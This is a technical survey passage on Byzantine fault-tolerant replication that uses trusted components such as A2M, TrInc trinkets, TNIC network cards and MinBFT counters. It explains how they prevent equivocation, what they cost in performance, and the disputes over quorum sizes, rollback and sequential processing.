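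To vote for a request with sequence number n in view v, a replica combines the two numbers into a single log position, n + v·2^y, where y is the number of bits set aside for n. Chun and colleagues suggest 96 bits for n and 64 for v. The replica uses advance to put the hash of its vote at that position, looks up the position to get an attestation, and sends the attestation with the vote. The recipient checks that the attestation is genuine, that it covers the expected log and position, and that the hash matches the vote. A faulty replica cannot evade the check by putting a conflicting vote at a new position, because the view and sequence number determine where every vote belongs.

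This allows a group of 2f + 1 replicas to use quorums of f + 1. Two such quorums may share only one replica, and that replica may be faulty, but it can obtain only one attested commit vote for a given position and view. Two correct replicas therefore cannot commit different requests there, because the shared replica would have needed two votes. The same argument applies one phase earlier to prepare votes, and before that to the leader's proposal.

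The following table compares the protocols in a group of seven replicas.

| | PBFT | A2M-PBFT-E | A2M-PBFT-EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested messages | None | Replies and checkpoints | Replies and all messages between replicas that affect agreement |
| Votes needed to commit | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Matching replies a client needs | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Faults tolerated with safety and liveness | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Faults tolerated with safety alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |

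Each A2M version has an advantage over the other. A2M-PBFT-EA keeps running with three faulty replicas. With four it guarantees nothing, whereas A2M-PBFT-E would still be safe. An operator can run A2M-PBFT-EA with the larger quorums, which gives it the same limits as A2M-PBFT-E. A bank might prefer that configuration. Chun and colleagues suggest the smaller quorums for systems where each extra replica is very expensive, such as software for space missions.

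The attestations also help protocols very different from PBFT, such as Query/Update (Q/U), in which clients send requests directly to the replicas without a leader. Q/U normally needs 5f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faults. Chun and colleagues sketch a version with A2M that needs 4f + 1.

### Replacing a leader when the only informed replica may be faulty

Replicas that replace a failed leader must carry over every request that a correct replica may already have committed. In PBFT, the quorum that installs the new leader always includes a correct replica that knows about those requests. With quorums of f + 1, the only member that knows about them may be faulty. That replica cannot alter its past votes, but it might leave out the most recent ones.

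A2M-PBFT-EA uses the "skipped" answer to prevent this. Before a replica can help install a new leader, it must advance its commit log to the last position of the old view. It then reports its votes and attaches an attestation for the position after the last reported vote, which must show that the log jumped from there to the end of the view. If a replica voted to commit requests 1 to 5 and wants to hide the fifth vote, it needs an attestation that position 5 was skipped, but the component will attest only to the vote stored there. The replica therefore can't produce a valid message without revealing that vote.

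The jump also uses up every remaining position in the old view, so the replica cannot later help commit anything there. The replicas begin the procedure by exchanging random numbers and hashing them together into a shared nonce, so old attestations are of no use.

The host can never fill a position once the log has advanced past it, so using the log this way forces correct replicas to handle requests one at a time and in order, whereas PBFT can work on several at once. *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) counts this restriction among the main weaknesses of the protocols that followed A2M-PBFT-EA's design.

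They also question what liveness means for the client. Suppose that in a group of three, B commits a request with the help of the faulty replica A, while C is cut off. If A then sends the client nothing, the client has only one of the two replies it needs, so it cannot tell that the request has gone through. Bessani and colleagues reply that this can happen in any protocol whose clients wait for n − f matching replies, with or without trusted components, including PBFT when it uses its shortcut for read-only requests. They argue that designers can fix the problem without adding replicas. Their reply is persuasive about the cause, but a client of A2M-PBFT-EA as published could still be left waiting.

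### What it cost in 2007

Chun and colleagues tested the protocols on 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 machines connected by a 100-megabit switch, with four replicas for A2M-PBFT-E and three for A2M-PBFT-EA. The main test unpacked and compiled a small text editor on a replicated file system, which took about 14,500 operations. They averaged the results of ten runs.

A plain, unreplicated file server took 23.7 seconds and PBFT took 28.4. A2M-PBFT-E took 28.9 seconds, 1.8% longer than PBFT, and A2M-PBFT-EA took 29.5 seconds, 4.1% longer than PBFT. A2M-PBFT-EA was about 24% slower than the plain server, but most of that slowdown comes from PBFT itself, which was 19.5% slower than the plain server.

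Those results are for attestations made with MACs. With digital signatures, A2M-PBFT-E took 41.8 seconds and A2M-PBFT-EA took 61.9, more than twice as long as PBFT. MACs take less computation, but *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, describes a drawback of using them in its own, simpler trusted component. The shared keys must stay inside the components, so ordinary software must call the component to check a MAC, but can check a signature itself.

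The test also left out two important parts of the design. A2M ran as a library in the same address space as the program it was supposed to restrain, so nothing isolated it from a compromised host. Veronese and colleagues later claimed the first implementations with some isolation for a component of this kind. The tested version of A2M-PBFT-EA also lacked the procedure for replacing a leader. The 4% figure therefore measures overhead when nothing goes wrong, and only the written proof covers the protocol's behaviour under a faulty leader.

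To account for the missing isolation, Chun and colleagues added an artificial delay to every call to the component. In the results above, this delay is 1 microsecond, roughly the time of a system call. They also tested longer delays and batching, in which a replica combines several calls into one. The table gives the total time in seconds for the same compilation job.

| Added delay per call | A2M-PBFT-E | A2M-PBFT-EA | A2M-PBFT-EA with batching |
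|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 10 microseconds | 29.6 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| 50 microseconds | 32.7 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| 250 microseconds | 48.8 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| 1,000 microseconds | 117.6 | 192.5 | 101.6 |

A2M-PBFT-EA slows down more because it calls the component at every step of agreement. The slowdown is modest when each call takes 50 microseconds, but when each call takes a millisecond, the job takes six and a half times as long as it does with 1-microsecond calls, or about three and a half times as long with batching.

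### Five places to put the component

The delay depends on where the component runs, and so does the kind of attacker it can withstand. Chun and colleagues compare five options.

- A separate service. An outside provider, or a hardened machine, runs A2M and the host calls it over the network. The host's hardware, operating system and application can all fail without affecting the logs. However, every user of the logs depends on reaching the service, and a call within one local network already takes about a millisecond. This suits systems that change slowly, such as archives, backup services and certificate authorities.
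- An isolated process. A2M shares the host's memory with the application, and a type-safe language or runtime, such as the Java virtual machine, keeps them apart. Calls take about a microsecond, but the runtime and the operating system beneath it have to be free of exploitable flaws.
- A separate virtual machine. A2M runs on its own minimal operating system, so an attacker can take over the main operating system without reaching it. The hypervisor and the minimal system both have to be secure.
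- The hypervisor itself. This removes the second operating system from what users have to trust. Calls again take about a microsecond.
- Tamper-resistant hardware. A2M runs in a secure chip or on a plug-in card with its own processor, which resists even an owner with electrical probes, short of extremely expensive physical attacks. It could also be the fastest option, but new hardware is costly and slow to become common.

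Of these, only the separate service and the tamper-resistant hardware withstand a malicious owner. The 4% figure is based on a 1-microsecond delay, which represents an isolated process or a hypervisor, so the figure does not apply to systems that must withstand such an owner. The delay for the separate service is at the bottom of the table.

Suitable hardware has since become easier to find. According to *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021), the protected execution areas in ordinary processors, such as Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone, offer non-equivocation guarantees similar to A2M's. Giantsidi and colleagues rebuilt A2M on several of these newer platforms and filled a log with 100 million entries, about 9.3 gigabytes. (They describe the original as running on SGX, but the 2007 prototype was the plain software library.)

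Giantsidi and colleagues found that with the whole log inside an SGX enclave, an append took 2.6 microseconds. Lookups were about 66 times slower than in ordinary memory, because the enclave had only 94 megabytes and had to keep moving data in and out. Their own design, based on a trusted network card, leaves the log in ordinary memory and protects only the step that makes each attestation. An append then took 6.3 microseconds and a lookup about 4 nanoseconds. However, this test emulated the card's delay, and a single attestation on the real card took 23 microseconds, 16 of them spent moving data. The lookup time covers only a memory read, and whoever receives the entry still has to verify it. Even so, 23 microseconds is within the range in which the 2007 protocols slowed down only moderately.

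The enclave result supports an objection that Veronese and colleagues had already raised. A component is easier to trust if it is simple enough to verify, but A2M's logs can grow considerably, and it offers several operations on them. Chun and colleagues had considered putting an entire replication protocol inside the trusted component, but rejected this because it would need network connections and far more state. They also conceded that A2M does more than some of its uses require. Comparing whole histories requires a log with a running digest, but for the votes in A2M-PBFT-EA, a component that binds each message to one number would be enough.

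## How small can the trusted device be?

A component that only numbers its host's messages can be much smaller than A2M. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces it to little more than a secret key and a counter that never decreases. *uBFT* (2022), a paper on fast replication, notes that a smaller trusted base is less likely to contain bugs and vulnerabilities.

TrInc is short for "trusted incrementer", and each device is called a trinket. A trinket uses only its own stored state and doesn't read the host's memory or software, so it can connect to the host through a USB port.

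### What a trinket stores

The manufacturer gives each trinket a public and a private key, an identity I (usually the hash of the public key), and a certificate showing that the keys belong to a genuine trinket. The trinket holds one or more counters, each with an identity i, a current value c (initially 0), and optionally a key K shared with other trinkets. It also keeps a short queue of recent attestations so that the host can recover any it loses in a power failure.

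One counter is enough in theory, but a host may take part in several protocols at once, and it is simpler to give each protocol its own counter. The host can therefore create and delete counters. The owner of a dishonest host could exploit this by using counter 1 up to the value 50, deleting it, creating it again at 0, and binding new messages to the same fifty numbers.

To prevent this, the trinket keeps a meta-counter M of how many counters it has ever created. Each creation raises M by one, and the new value becomes the new counter's identity. M never goes down, so a deleted counter's identity is never reused. As with A2M's modules and logs, recipients still have to know which trinket and which counter to accept for each purpose.

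### The Attest call

To send a message m, the host computes its hash h, picks a new counter value c′, and calls Attest(i, c′, h). The trinket then does the following.

1. It checks that counter i exists, and reads the counter's value c and key K.
2. It checks that c ≤ c′. If not, the call fails.
3. It signs the statement (I, i, c, c′, h) with K, or with its private key if the counter has no shared key.
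4. It adds this attestation to the queue, pushing out the oldest one.
5. It sets the counter to c′.
6. It returns the attestation to the host.

Suppose Mallory's counter 1 stands at 4, and she makes three calls.

| Call | Old and new value | Numbers used up | What the attestation proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attest(1, 6, hash of "pay Alice") | 4, 6 | 5 and 6 | "Pay Alice" belongs to 6, and nothing belongs to 5 |
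| Attest(1, 6, z) | 6, 6 | None | The counter stood at 6 when the trinket signed z |
| Attest(1, 7, hash of "pay Bob") | 6, 7 | 7 | "Pay Bob" belongs to 7 |

An attestation that raises the counter from c to c′ covers the interval (c, c′], meaning every whole number above c up to and including c′. The next attestation starts from c′, so the intervals of a single counter never overlap, and no number can belong to two messages. In terms of the formal definition, the context identifier consists of the trinket, the counter and the new value.

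Levin and colleagues list four ways this could fail. A counter could decrease, or two counters could share an identity, but the design rules out both. Someone could break the cryptography, though it is standard to assume that nobody can. Finally, two trinkets could share an identity, and preventing that depends on the manufacturer's honesty.

Recipients need to see the old value as well as the new one. If the first attestation contained only the number 6, its recipient could not tell whether Mallory had used 5 for a message to somebody else. Recipients also need the old value because Mallory can call Attest(1, 6, hash of "pay Carol") while the counter stands at 6, and the trinket will sign it. The attestation will show 6 as both the old and the new value, which marks it as a status report, not a message bound to 6. Recipients must reject it as proof of a payment instruction.

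Suppose z is a nonce that Dana sent to Mallory just before the second call. As with A2M's end attestations, the nonce shows that the status report is fresh, so Dana knows the counter had reached 6 by then. She can ask Mallory for attestations that together cover every number from 1 to 6. If Mallory leaves out "pay Alice", the remaining attestations stop at 4, and Dana can see that something is missing.

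### Shared keys without losing transferability

Public-key signatures are slow, so a group of users can share a symmetric key instead. A session administrator they all trust generates the key and encrypts it separately for each trinket. The hosts pass on the encrypted key but cannot read it. To check an attestation, a recipient gives it to its own trinket, which holds the same key.

Unlike ordinary MACs, these attestations are transferable, meaning any member of the group can forward one to any other member as evidence. Only the trinkets and the administrator have the key, and each trinket includes its own identity in everything it signs, so Bob's trinket can check Alice's attestations but cannot produce one in her name. The administrator could forge attestations from anybody, because he or she knows the key outside a trinket.

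### Why a counter and a key are the minimum

A device that attests to n messages needs at least log₂(n) bits of storage. Levin and colleagues give a short pigeonhole argument for this. With fewer bits, the device has fewer than n possible states, but it has to attest to all n messages or the protocol would halt. It must therefore be in the same state for at least two of them, say the third and the eighth.

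When the eighth message arrives, the device is in the same state as before it attested to the third, so it has no record of the third message. A malicious host can now submit a conflicting version of that message, and the device will attest to it too.

The host cannot supply the missing memory, even in encrypted form, because it could return an old copy. The device itself has to store a record of its own progress, but very little else. For the log of 100 million entries in the A2M test described earlier, the bound is 27 bits.

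Besides memory, the device needs a secret that the host cannot read, because recipients see only the attestations and not the device. If Mallory could forge them, she could leave the trinket unplugged and write attestations for two contradictory statements. Beyond this minimum, a real trinket also stores the meta-counter, the queue and the manufacturer's certificate.

### Building A2M from two counters

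Levin and colleagues showed that a trinket can replace A2M. Each log uses a high counter, H, for the position of its newest entry and a low counter, L, for the position of the oldest entry it still holds. The host stores the entries in its ordinary memory, each next to its attestation.

- Append. The host calls Attest on the high counter with the value H + 1 and the hash of the new entry, and saves the result.
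- Advance. The host does the same with a higher position n in place of H + 1.
- Lookup. If n lies between L and H, the host returns the stored entry whose interval contains n, without calling the trinket. If that interval ends at n, the entry is the value at n. If it ends later, the log skipped n. When n is above H or below L, the host gets a status report from the high or low counter, with the verifier's nonce and the words "too early" or "forgotten" hashed into it.
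- End. The host returns the newest entry with a status report from the high counter, which includes the verifier's nonce.
- Truncate. The host deletes the old entries and raises the low counter to the new starting position.

Ordinary memory is safe here because the host cannot change an entry without invalidating its attestation. If the host deletes an entry it should keep, a verifier will notice that the host has no valid entry for that position.

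The log can now grow as large as the host's disk, whereas under A2M the size of the trusted memory limits how much history a protocol can keep before it has to truncate. But each attestation covers only the hash of a single entry, not A2M's running digest of the whole history. Giantsidi and colleagues added the running digest back as an option in their later version of A2M.

### PeerReview with fewer messages

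In the original PeerReview, the exchange of signed log heads between different nodes' witnesses uses more traffic than any other step, and it exists only to find forks. Levin and colleagues gave every node a trinket and a log of the kind just described. Each node records every message it sends or receives in this log and ignores any incoming message that lacks an attestation from the sender's log.

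To audit a node, a witness sends a nonce and the last position it has checked, n. The node returns a status report showing its current position, n′, and sends every entry from n + 1 to n′ with their attestations. The witness doesn't need log heads from anyone else, because the node has only one log to show. The witness then replays the entries through the reference program as before.

If each node has ψ witnesses, the extra traffic now grows in proportion to ψ instead of ψ². With five witnesses, this eliminates up to 25 transfers of log heads between one node's witnesses and another's. Levin and colleagues used the email traffic from the original study to estimate the savings.

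PeerReview's other limitations remain. The program must be deterministic, detection comes after the fault, and a node that receives no acknowledgement of a message must issue a challenge.

### A peer that hides a piece

BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which users, called peers, download a large file in pieces and trade those pieces with one another. Each peer tells its neighbours which pieces it has, using a list called a bitfield. A peer uploads only to those who have pieces it wants, so each peer benefits when its neighbours keep wanting pieces from it.

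This gives peers a reason to lie. Suppose Mallory has pieces p and q, and two neighbours want both pieces. If she admits to having both, one neighbour may take p and the other q, and they can then trade with each other instead of with her. If she mentions only p, both neighbours take p and have nothing new to offer each other. When she then reveals q, they both have to trade with her again to get it.

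Levin and colleagues count it as equivocation when Mallory acknowledges piece q to the peer that sent it but tells others she doesn't have it. Their remedy is to make her trinket's counter equal the number of pieces she has received. After each new piece, she binds her updated bitfield to the next counter value, and she must show her latest attestation to any neighbour that asks.

This seems sufficient, since Mallory cannot bind two bitfields to the same number. However, she can still cheat as follows.

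1. Alice sends Mallory piece a. Mallory binds the bitfield {a} to counter value 1 and shows it to Alice.
2. Bob sends her piece b and Charlie sends her piece c. Mallory waits until she has both.
3. She binds the bitfield {b, c} to counter value 2 and shows the same attestation to Bob and Charlie.

Mallory has three pieces, but she has hidden piece a from both Bob and Charlie. Everything appears to be in order to them, because each finds his own piece in the bitfield, and the bitfield's two pieces match the counter value of 2. The trinket worked correctly, and no counter value has two meanings. The flaw is in what Mallory attests to, because nothing forces her to use a separate counter value for each piece she acknowledges.

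The solution is to include the most recently received piece in every attestation. Bob now expects the attestation to name b as the latest piece, and Charlie expects it to name c. No single attestation can name both, so Mallory has to raise the counter to 3 and present a bitfield with three pieces. She must now report the right number of pieces, but she could still list one she doesn't have in place of a, at least until a neighbour asked her for it.

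Levin and colleagues tested the corrected scheme with one seeder, a peer that starts with the whole file, and 23 downloading peers, one of which under-reported the pieces it had. Honest peers stopped sending to the under-reporter once they caught it. The experiment used a real BitTorrent program with a simulated fast trinket, so it tested the incentives but not the speed of any device.

In one typical run, the peer that under-reported needed 27% more time than the average honest peer to finish its download. It would have done worse if the seeder had also cut it off, but Levin and colleagues had the seeder keep serving such peers so that one whose disk had failed could still get its pieces back. The under-reporter got 73% of its pieces from the seeder, compared with an average of 11% for the others. Under this scheme, a peer can still take one piece from each neighbour and give nothing in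 return.

The same approach could catch other parties that hide something they have already acknowledged. For example, an internet name server can answer a query with an out-of-date record whose signature is still valid. Levin and colleagues suggest having the server attest to each update it receives, so that it could not later act as if the update had never arrived, but they did not build this system.

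### Too slow on a smartcard

Levin and colleagues built their trinket from a commercial smartcard in a USB reader. With a shared key, the card took 129 milliseconds to attest to a new message and 106 to produce a status report. With its private key, the same operations took 230 and 198 milliseconds. Checking an attestation made with a shared key took another 86 milliseconds on the recipient's card.

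At 129 milliseconds per message, a host can send fewer than eight attested messages per second. In Chun and colleagues' tests of A2M, even one-millisecond calls were a severe burden.

Shared keys helped less than Levin and colleagues had expected. On an ordinary PC, the symmetric operation was over 500 times as fast as the public-key one, but on the card it was less than twice as fast. They thought the card was slow overall because manufacturers designed trusted chips to do a few operations while a computer starts up, whereas TrInc may need several for every message. They proposed a faster version that keeps its counters in battery-backed memory instead of slow flash memory.

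They also put a full A2M on the same card to compare the two designs. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Operation | Log built on TrInc | A2M on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Append | 187.6 | 551.9 |
| Look up a stored entry | 0.01 | 304.1 |
| Look up a position beyond the end | 162.2 | 289.7 |
| Look up a forgotten position | 162.4 | 350.5 |
| End | 162.3 | 294.2 |
| Truncate | 187.9 | 29.0 |
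| Advance | 187.8 | 288.2 |

The TrInc version gains the most in looking up stored entries, which it reads from the PC's memory. A2M is faster only at truncation, because it moves the starting position and delays signing until somebody asks for a forgotten entry. Levin and colleagues expected the two designs to perform about equally well on better hardware, which would leave simplicity as TrInc's main advantage.

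### TNIC: counters in the network card

Giantsidi and colleagues moved the counter to the network card, which every message already has to pass through. Their trusted card, TNIC, uses a reprogrammable chip. Its trusted part, the attestation kernel, sits between the host's memory and the circuits that send and receive packets. The kernel stores secret keys and counters, and it has a circuit that computes MACs.

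Each connection, or session, has one counter for sending and one for receiving. When the host sends a message, the card takes the next sending number, computes a MAC over the message, the number and the card's identity, and attaches the resulting 64-byte attestation. The receiving card recomputes the MAC and checks that the number is the next one it expects. It passes the message to the host only if both checks succeed.

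In TrInc, the host can skip numbers, and recipients have to look for the gaps. TNIC's numbers rise one at a time, and the receiving card rejects anything out of order, so a sender cannot withhold message 5 and still get message 6 accepted. As with trinkets, the keys stay inside the cards, which makes the MACs transferable between cards. Clients may be dishonest and must not hold the shared keys, so the card signs its replies to them with a private key.

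Each session has its own counter, however, so a host with separate sessions to Bob and Carol could send each a different message number 5. To address a group safely, the host has its card attest to the message once and sends every recipient the same attested copy. As in BitTorrent, the designer has to make sure that one number stands for one decision across the whole group.

Giantsidi and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that every message a card accepts came from a genuine card, and that a card never accepts a message twice, out of order, or after missing an earlier one. These proofs assume perfect cryptography and apply to a model of the protocol, not to the circuit itself. They cover only what each card accepts, so consistency across a group still depends on sending everyone the same attested copy.

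The trusted part of TNIC is 2,114 lines of hardware code. For comparison, Giantsidi and colleagues ran Raft, a crash-tolerant replication protocol, entirely inside protected virtual machines, which meant trusting about 2.3 million lines, nearly all of them in the operating system.

At 23 microseconds per attestation, TNIC was more than 5,000 times faster than the 2009 smartcard with a shared key, and at least twice as fast as the same function inside a protected area of an Intel or AMD processor. But sending a message through TNIC took between 3 and 20 times as long as through an equivalent card without attestations. The slowdown grows with message size because the card has to compute the MAC one block after another.

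The results for whole systems are less direct because Giantsidi and colleagues did not have enough cards for all three servers. They ran the software on ordinary network hardware and added pauses to imitate TNIC's delays. In this setup, a replicated counter that tolerates one Byzantine fault among three machines had 4 to 6 times the throughput of versions that used Intel's or AMD's protected areas. An unprotected software library was 2.4 times as fast as TNIC.

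Giantsidi and colleagues also rebuilt PeerReview, with one witness that audited the log after every message. Auditing took about 17 microseconds, or a quarter of the total delay. They expect real TNIC hardware to do better, because the network software in these tests was at least three times slower than the card's own networking. They did not implement the procedure for replacing a failed leader, so the figures for the replicated counter cover only normal operation.

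The TNIC paper estimates that one card could support at most 32 connections at once, because each needs its own copy of the attestation kernel. The paper's general method for converting crash-tolerant systems also works only for deterministic programs, because the receiver checks a sender's output by simulating what the sender should have done.

The smaller trusted base also makes the system somewhat slower. Raft inside protected virtual machines had about 2.5 times the throughput of the replicated counter on TNIC, mainly because Raft needs only one phase to commit a request. But Raft tolerates only crashes, so it is safe only if all 2.3 million lines of trusted code behave correctly.

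## How do consensus protocols use trusted counters, and does it pay?

A trusted counter ensures that no two messages from one machine share a number, but a faulty leader can still give conflicting orders different numbers. Bessani and colleagues describe two ways for a protocol to deal with this, which they call detecting and preventing equivocation. A protocol detects it by having the device number the leader's statements consecutively and having the other replicas refuse to skip any. Prevention requires the protocol to fix in advance which number belongs to which decision.

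### Refusing to go past a gap

MinBFT, a protocol that Veronese and colleagues built on a counter similar to TrInc, relies on detection. Its trusted device, USIG (unique sequential identifier generator), has only two functions. The call createUI(m) raises the counter by one and returns a certificate that ties the new value to message m, and verifyUI checks such a certificate. The host cannot choose a number or skip any, so each machine's certified messages form a single sequence with no gaps.

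In an example from Bessani and colleagues, a leader makes two conflicting statements, x and y, which its device stamps 47 and 55. The other replicas process the leader's statements strictly in numerical order. The table shows what happens to a replica that receives all the leader's other statements.

| What the replica receives | Last number it processes normally | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both x and y | 54 | It accepts x, finds the conflict at 55, and ignores the leader from then on |
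| x but not y | 54 | It accepts x and waits for number 55 |
| y but not x | 46 | It accepts neither, because 47 is missing |
| Neither | 46 | It accepts neither |

No correct replica ever accepts y. If the leader sends x to Bob's replica and y to Carol's, Bob's accepts x and Carol's stops at 46. Carol's replica loses time but accepts nothing that contradicts Bob's.

Each receiver records the highest counter value it has processed from every other machine and processes each machine's messages in order. This applies to proposals, votes, checkpoints and the messages that replace a leader. If a message goes missing, the receiver can't process later ones from the same machine until the sender resends the missing one.

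### Fixing the number in advance

*Hybrids on Steroids* (Behl, Distler and Kapitza, 2017) presents Hybster, a protocol designed for Intel's SGX that prevents equivocation. According to Bessani and colleagues, a fixed rule derives each certificate's identifier from the sender, the view, the position in the order of requests and the protocol phase. For example, one identifier might stand for "A's proposal for position 12 in view 3", and A's device will bind only one message to it.

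A replica waiting for this proposal already knows which identifier to expect, so it can check the certificate and accept the proposal at once, no matter what other messages A has sent or to whom. A2M-PBFT-EA works the same way, with log positions as identifiers.

In return, the device must also accept a number chosen by the host, check that it is still free, and provide proof when the host skips a range, as happens when the leader changes. Bessani and colleagues consider the added complexity modest for Hybster, though it depends on the protocol.

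Hybster and MinBFT both satisfy the formal definition of non-equivocation, but they use different context identifiers. Hybster's identifies the decision a statement is about, while MinBFT's gives only the statement's place in the sender's history. A receiver in MinBFT therefore needs the whole history to know that nothing contradicts the statement.

### MinBFT's two phases

MinBFT runs on 2f + 1 replicas and handles a request as follows.

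1. The client signs its request and sends it to every replica.
2. Prepare. The leader has its device stamp the request, then sends the request and certificate to the backups. The number also sets the request's place in the order of execution, so a leader that stamps "pay Alice" 47 and "pay Bob" 48 has merely put Alice's payment first.
3. Commit. Each backup checks that the proposal comes from the current leader, that the client's signature is valid, and that it has already accepted the request with the preceding number. It then stamps a commit message of its own, which includes the request and the leader's certificate, and sends this to all the others.
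4. A replica accepts the request once it has valid commit messages from f + 1 replicas. It executes the request and replies to the client, which waits for f + 1 matching results.

With a trusted counter, a protocol doesn't need the extra phase that PBFT uses to catch conflicting proposals. A leader also cannot exclude a backup just by withholding the proposal from it, because the backup can act on another replica's commit message.

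Numbering also prevents a faulty replica from hiding a vote during a change of leader. Each replica must list every message it has stamped since the last checkpoint, and its device stamps the list too. If a replica's last commit message was number 30 and it leaves that message out, its list ends at 29 but is stamped 31, so the other replicas reject it.

### How fast MinBFT ran

Veronese and colleagues tested MinBFT with f = 1 on 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 machines, with the counter in a separate virtual machine and MAC-based certificates. An empty request took 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the original PBFT. Most of that difference came from their Java code, since their Java version of PBFT took 1.8 milliseconds.

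At peak load, MinBFT handled about 10% more requests per second than PBFT. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because PBFT combined up to 70 requests in a batch and MinBFT up to 200. Isolating the counter in its own virtual machine reduced MinBFT's peak throughput by about 16%.

When Veronese and colleagues added network delays to imitate replicas in different places, MinBFT responded faster than PBFT once the delay exceeded 2 milliseconds. With f = 1, a backup needs only two commit messages, its own and the leader's, so it can execute a request almost as soon as the proposal arrives, an advantage that larger groups lose.

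Another version of MinBFT kept its counter on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found on many PC mainboards. This version can withstand a malicious administrator, though not a physical attack. The chip took 797 milliseconds to stamp a message, and each request needs two stamps in succession, so a request took about 1.6 seconds. The chip also allowed only one increment every 3.5 seconds. Batches of more than 20,000 requests still gave MinBFT a throughput of 23,404 requests per second, but they did not remove the wait, because MinBFT accepted nothing for 3.5 seconds and then worked through a burst.

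### The case for going back to 3f + 1

Gupta and colleagues argue that reducing the group to 2f + 1 replicas, as MinBFT does, is the wrong goal. They say such a group can leave clients without enough replies, depends on weak hardware, and has to process requests in sequence. They propose going back to 3f + 1 replicas and keeping the trusted counter for speed, and they describe two such protocols under the name FlexiTrust.

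In Flexi-BFT, only the leader uses its trusted device, once for each batch of requests. The backups vote with ordinary messages, and a request commits after 2f + 1 votes. As in PBFT, any two such quorums share a correct replica, so the backups' votes need no certificates. Because the counter prevents the leader from equivocating, Flexi-BFT needs only two phases, like MinBFT.

Flexi-ZZ removes the voting phase too. Replicas execute a request as soon as the leader's proposal arrives, and the client accepts the result after 2f + 1 matching replies. If the leader changes before enough replicas have executed the request, some may have to undo it. MinZZ, the comparable protocol with 2f + 1 replicas, needs replies from every replica to finish this quickly, so one unresponsive replica slows it down. Flexi-ZZ kept its speed when Gupta and colleagues stopped one backup.

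### Can clients get enough replies?

The objection about replies concerns the earlier case, in which faulty replica A helps B commit a request while C is cut off, then leaves the client one reply short. Gupta and colleagues add that the group may be unable to replace A as leader. C votes for a new leader, but the change takes two votes, and B has no reason to vote for it because it has already executed the request. C must also discard B's delayed messages when they arrive, because it has voted to leave the old view.

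PBFT avoids this because a quorum of 2f + 1 includes at least f + 1 correct replicas, and the client needs only f + 1 replies. Gupta and colleagues considered having every replica in a smaller group broadcast proof of each committed request, but they expected this to reduce throughput significantly, especially when f is large.

Bessani and colleagues accept that the problem is real but calculate that this remedy adds few messages if replicas process requests in large batches. The proof consists of f + 1 certified commit messages. With 500 requests per batch, MinBFT would send 2% more messages per request for f = 10 and 5% more for f = 30.

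Their bandwidth figures are less reassuring. With 256-byte requests, the proofs add 10% to traffic at f = 10 and 89% at f = 30. With one-kilobyte requests, they add 3% and 23%. Bessani and colleagues note that threshold signatures, which combine many signatures into one of fixed size, would shrink the proofs. Replicas could also wait briefly before sending a proof and skip it if the others had evidently decided already. The fault can therefore be repaired without extra replicas and with little overhead in small groups, but large groups handling small requests would need these refinements.

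Bessani and colleagues argue that the cause is that clients wait for n − f matching replies. If they are right, Flexi-ZZ also appears to be exposed, because its clients wait for 2f + 1 replies from 3f + 1 replicas. Flexi-BFT is not exposed, because its clients need only f + 1 replies.

### How good does the hardware have to be?

Gupta and colleagues object to the hardware because a counter in an SGX enclave can lose its stored value. In a rollback attack, an attacker returns the counter to an earlier state and can make it use a number twice. Counters that keep their value securely are slow. They give access times of 30 to 187 milliseconds for SGX's own persistent counters and 80 to 200 milliseconds for TPMs.

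Bessani and colleagues reply that this is a weakness of SGX, not of trusted counters in general, and that a protocol can work around it. Hybster keeps its key and counter only in protected memory, so a stopped device cannot resume from an old copy, and the protocol treats that replica as failed. Losing more than f devices would halt the service but not make it inconsistent.

FlexiTrust does not remove the danger of rollback either. It reduces the delay from secure counters, because only the leader has to wait for one. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect in a group of 97 replicas by adding artificial delays. The table gives peak throughput in requests per second.

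| Time per counter access | Flexi-ZZ | MinZZ | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 87,000 | 49,000 | 39,000 |
| 2 milliseconds | 50,000 | 47,000 | 35,000 |
| 2.5 milliseconds | 40,000 | 40,000 | 34,000 |
| 3 milliseconds | 34,000 | 33,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 milliseconds | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 milliseconds | 993 | 959 | 994 |

PBFT, which uses no trusted device, reached about 40,000 in the same setup, so Flexi-ZZ loses its lead once an access takes 2.5 milliseconds. With the secure counters that Gupta and colleagues list, all three would be far behind PBFT. A trusted network card like TNIC, which takes 23 microseconds per attestation, would be fast enough if its counter also survived a restart.

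Throughput with a slow counter depends heavily on batch size. A counter that takes 10 milliseconds per access allows 100 accesses per second, which gives 10,000 requests per second with 100 requests in each batch. The TPM version of MinBFT had a much slower counter but handled more than twice as many requests per second, because its batches were 200 times larger.

### Do trusted counters force work into sequence?

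This disagreement matters most for performance. PBFT can work on many batches of requests at once. Gupta and colleagues argue that protocols with 2f + 1 replicas cannot, so their throughput is at most the batch size divided by the product of the number of phases and the network's round-trip time. With batches of 100 requests and two phases, the limit is 50,000 requests per second if a round trip takes 1 millisecond, and 1,000 if it takes 50 milliseconds.

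Their reason is that a counter cannot go backward. If a backup receives request 8 before request 7 and has its device certify a vote for 8, the device can no longer certify one for 7.

Bessani and colleagues answer that this happens because the device stores only one number. A replica can use a separate counter for each phase, so that voting on one request overlaps with proposing the next. A device with slightly more memory could track which numbers in a range are free and certify them in any order, though Bessani and colleagues know of no detailed study of such a device. They also dispute the formula because it assumes every phase takes a full round trip. In protocols modelled on PBFT, the leader can send several proposals without waiting for votes.

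The original description of MinBFT partly supports each side. Veronese and colleagues write that the leader can send many proposals without waiting, as Bessani and colleagues maintain. The example of requests 7 and 8 does not quite fit MinBFT either, because a backup's device gives its next number to any vote, regardless of the request. However, a backup may vote for a request only after accepting the previous one, so the voting is still sequential.

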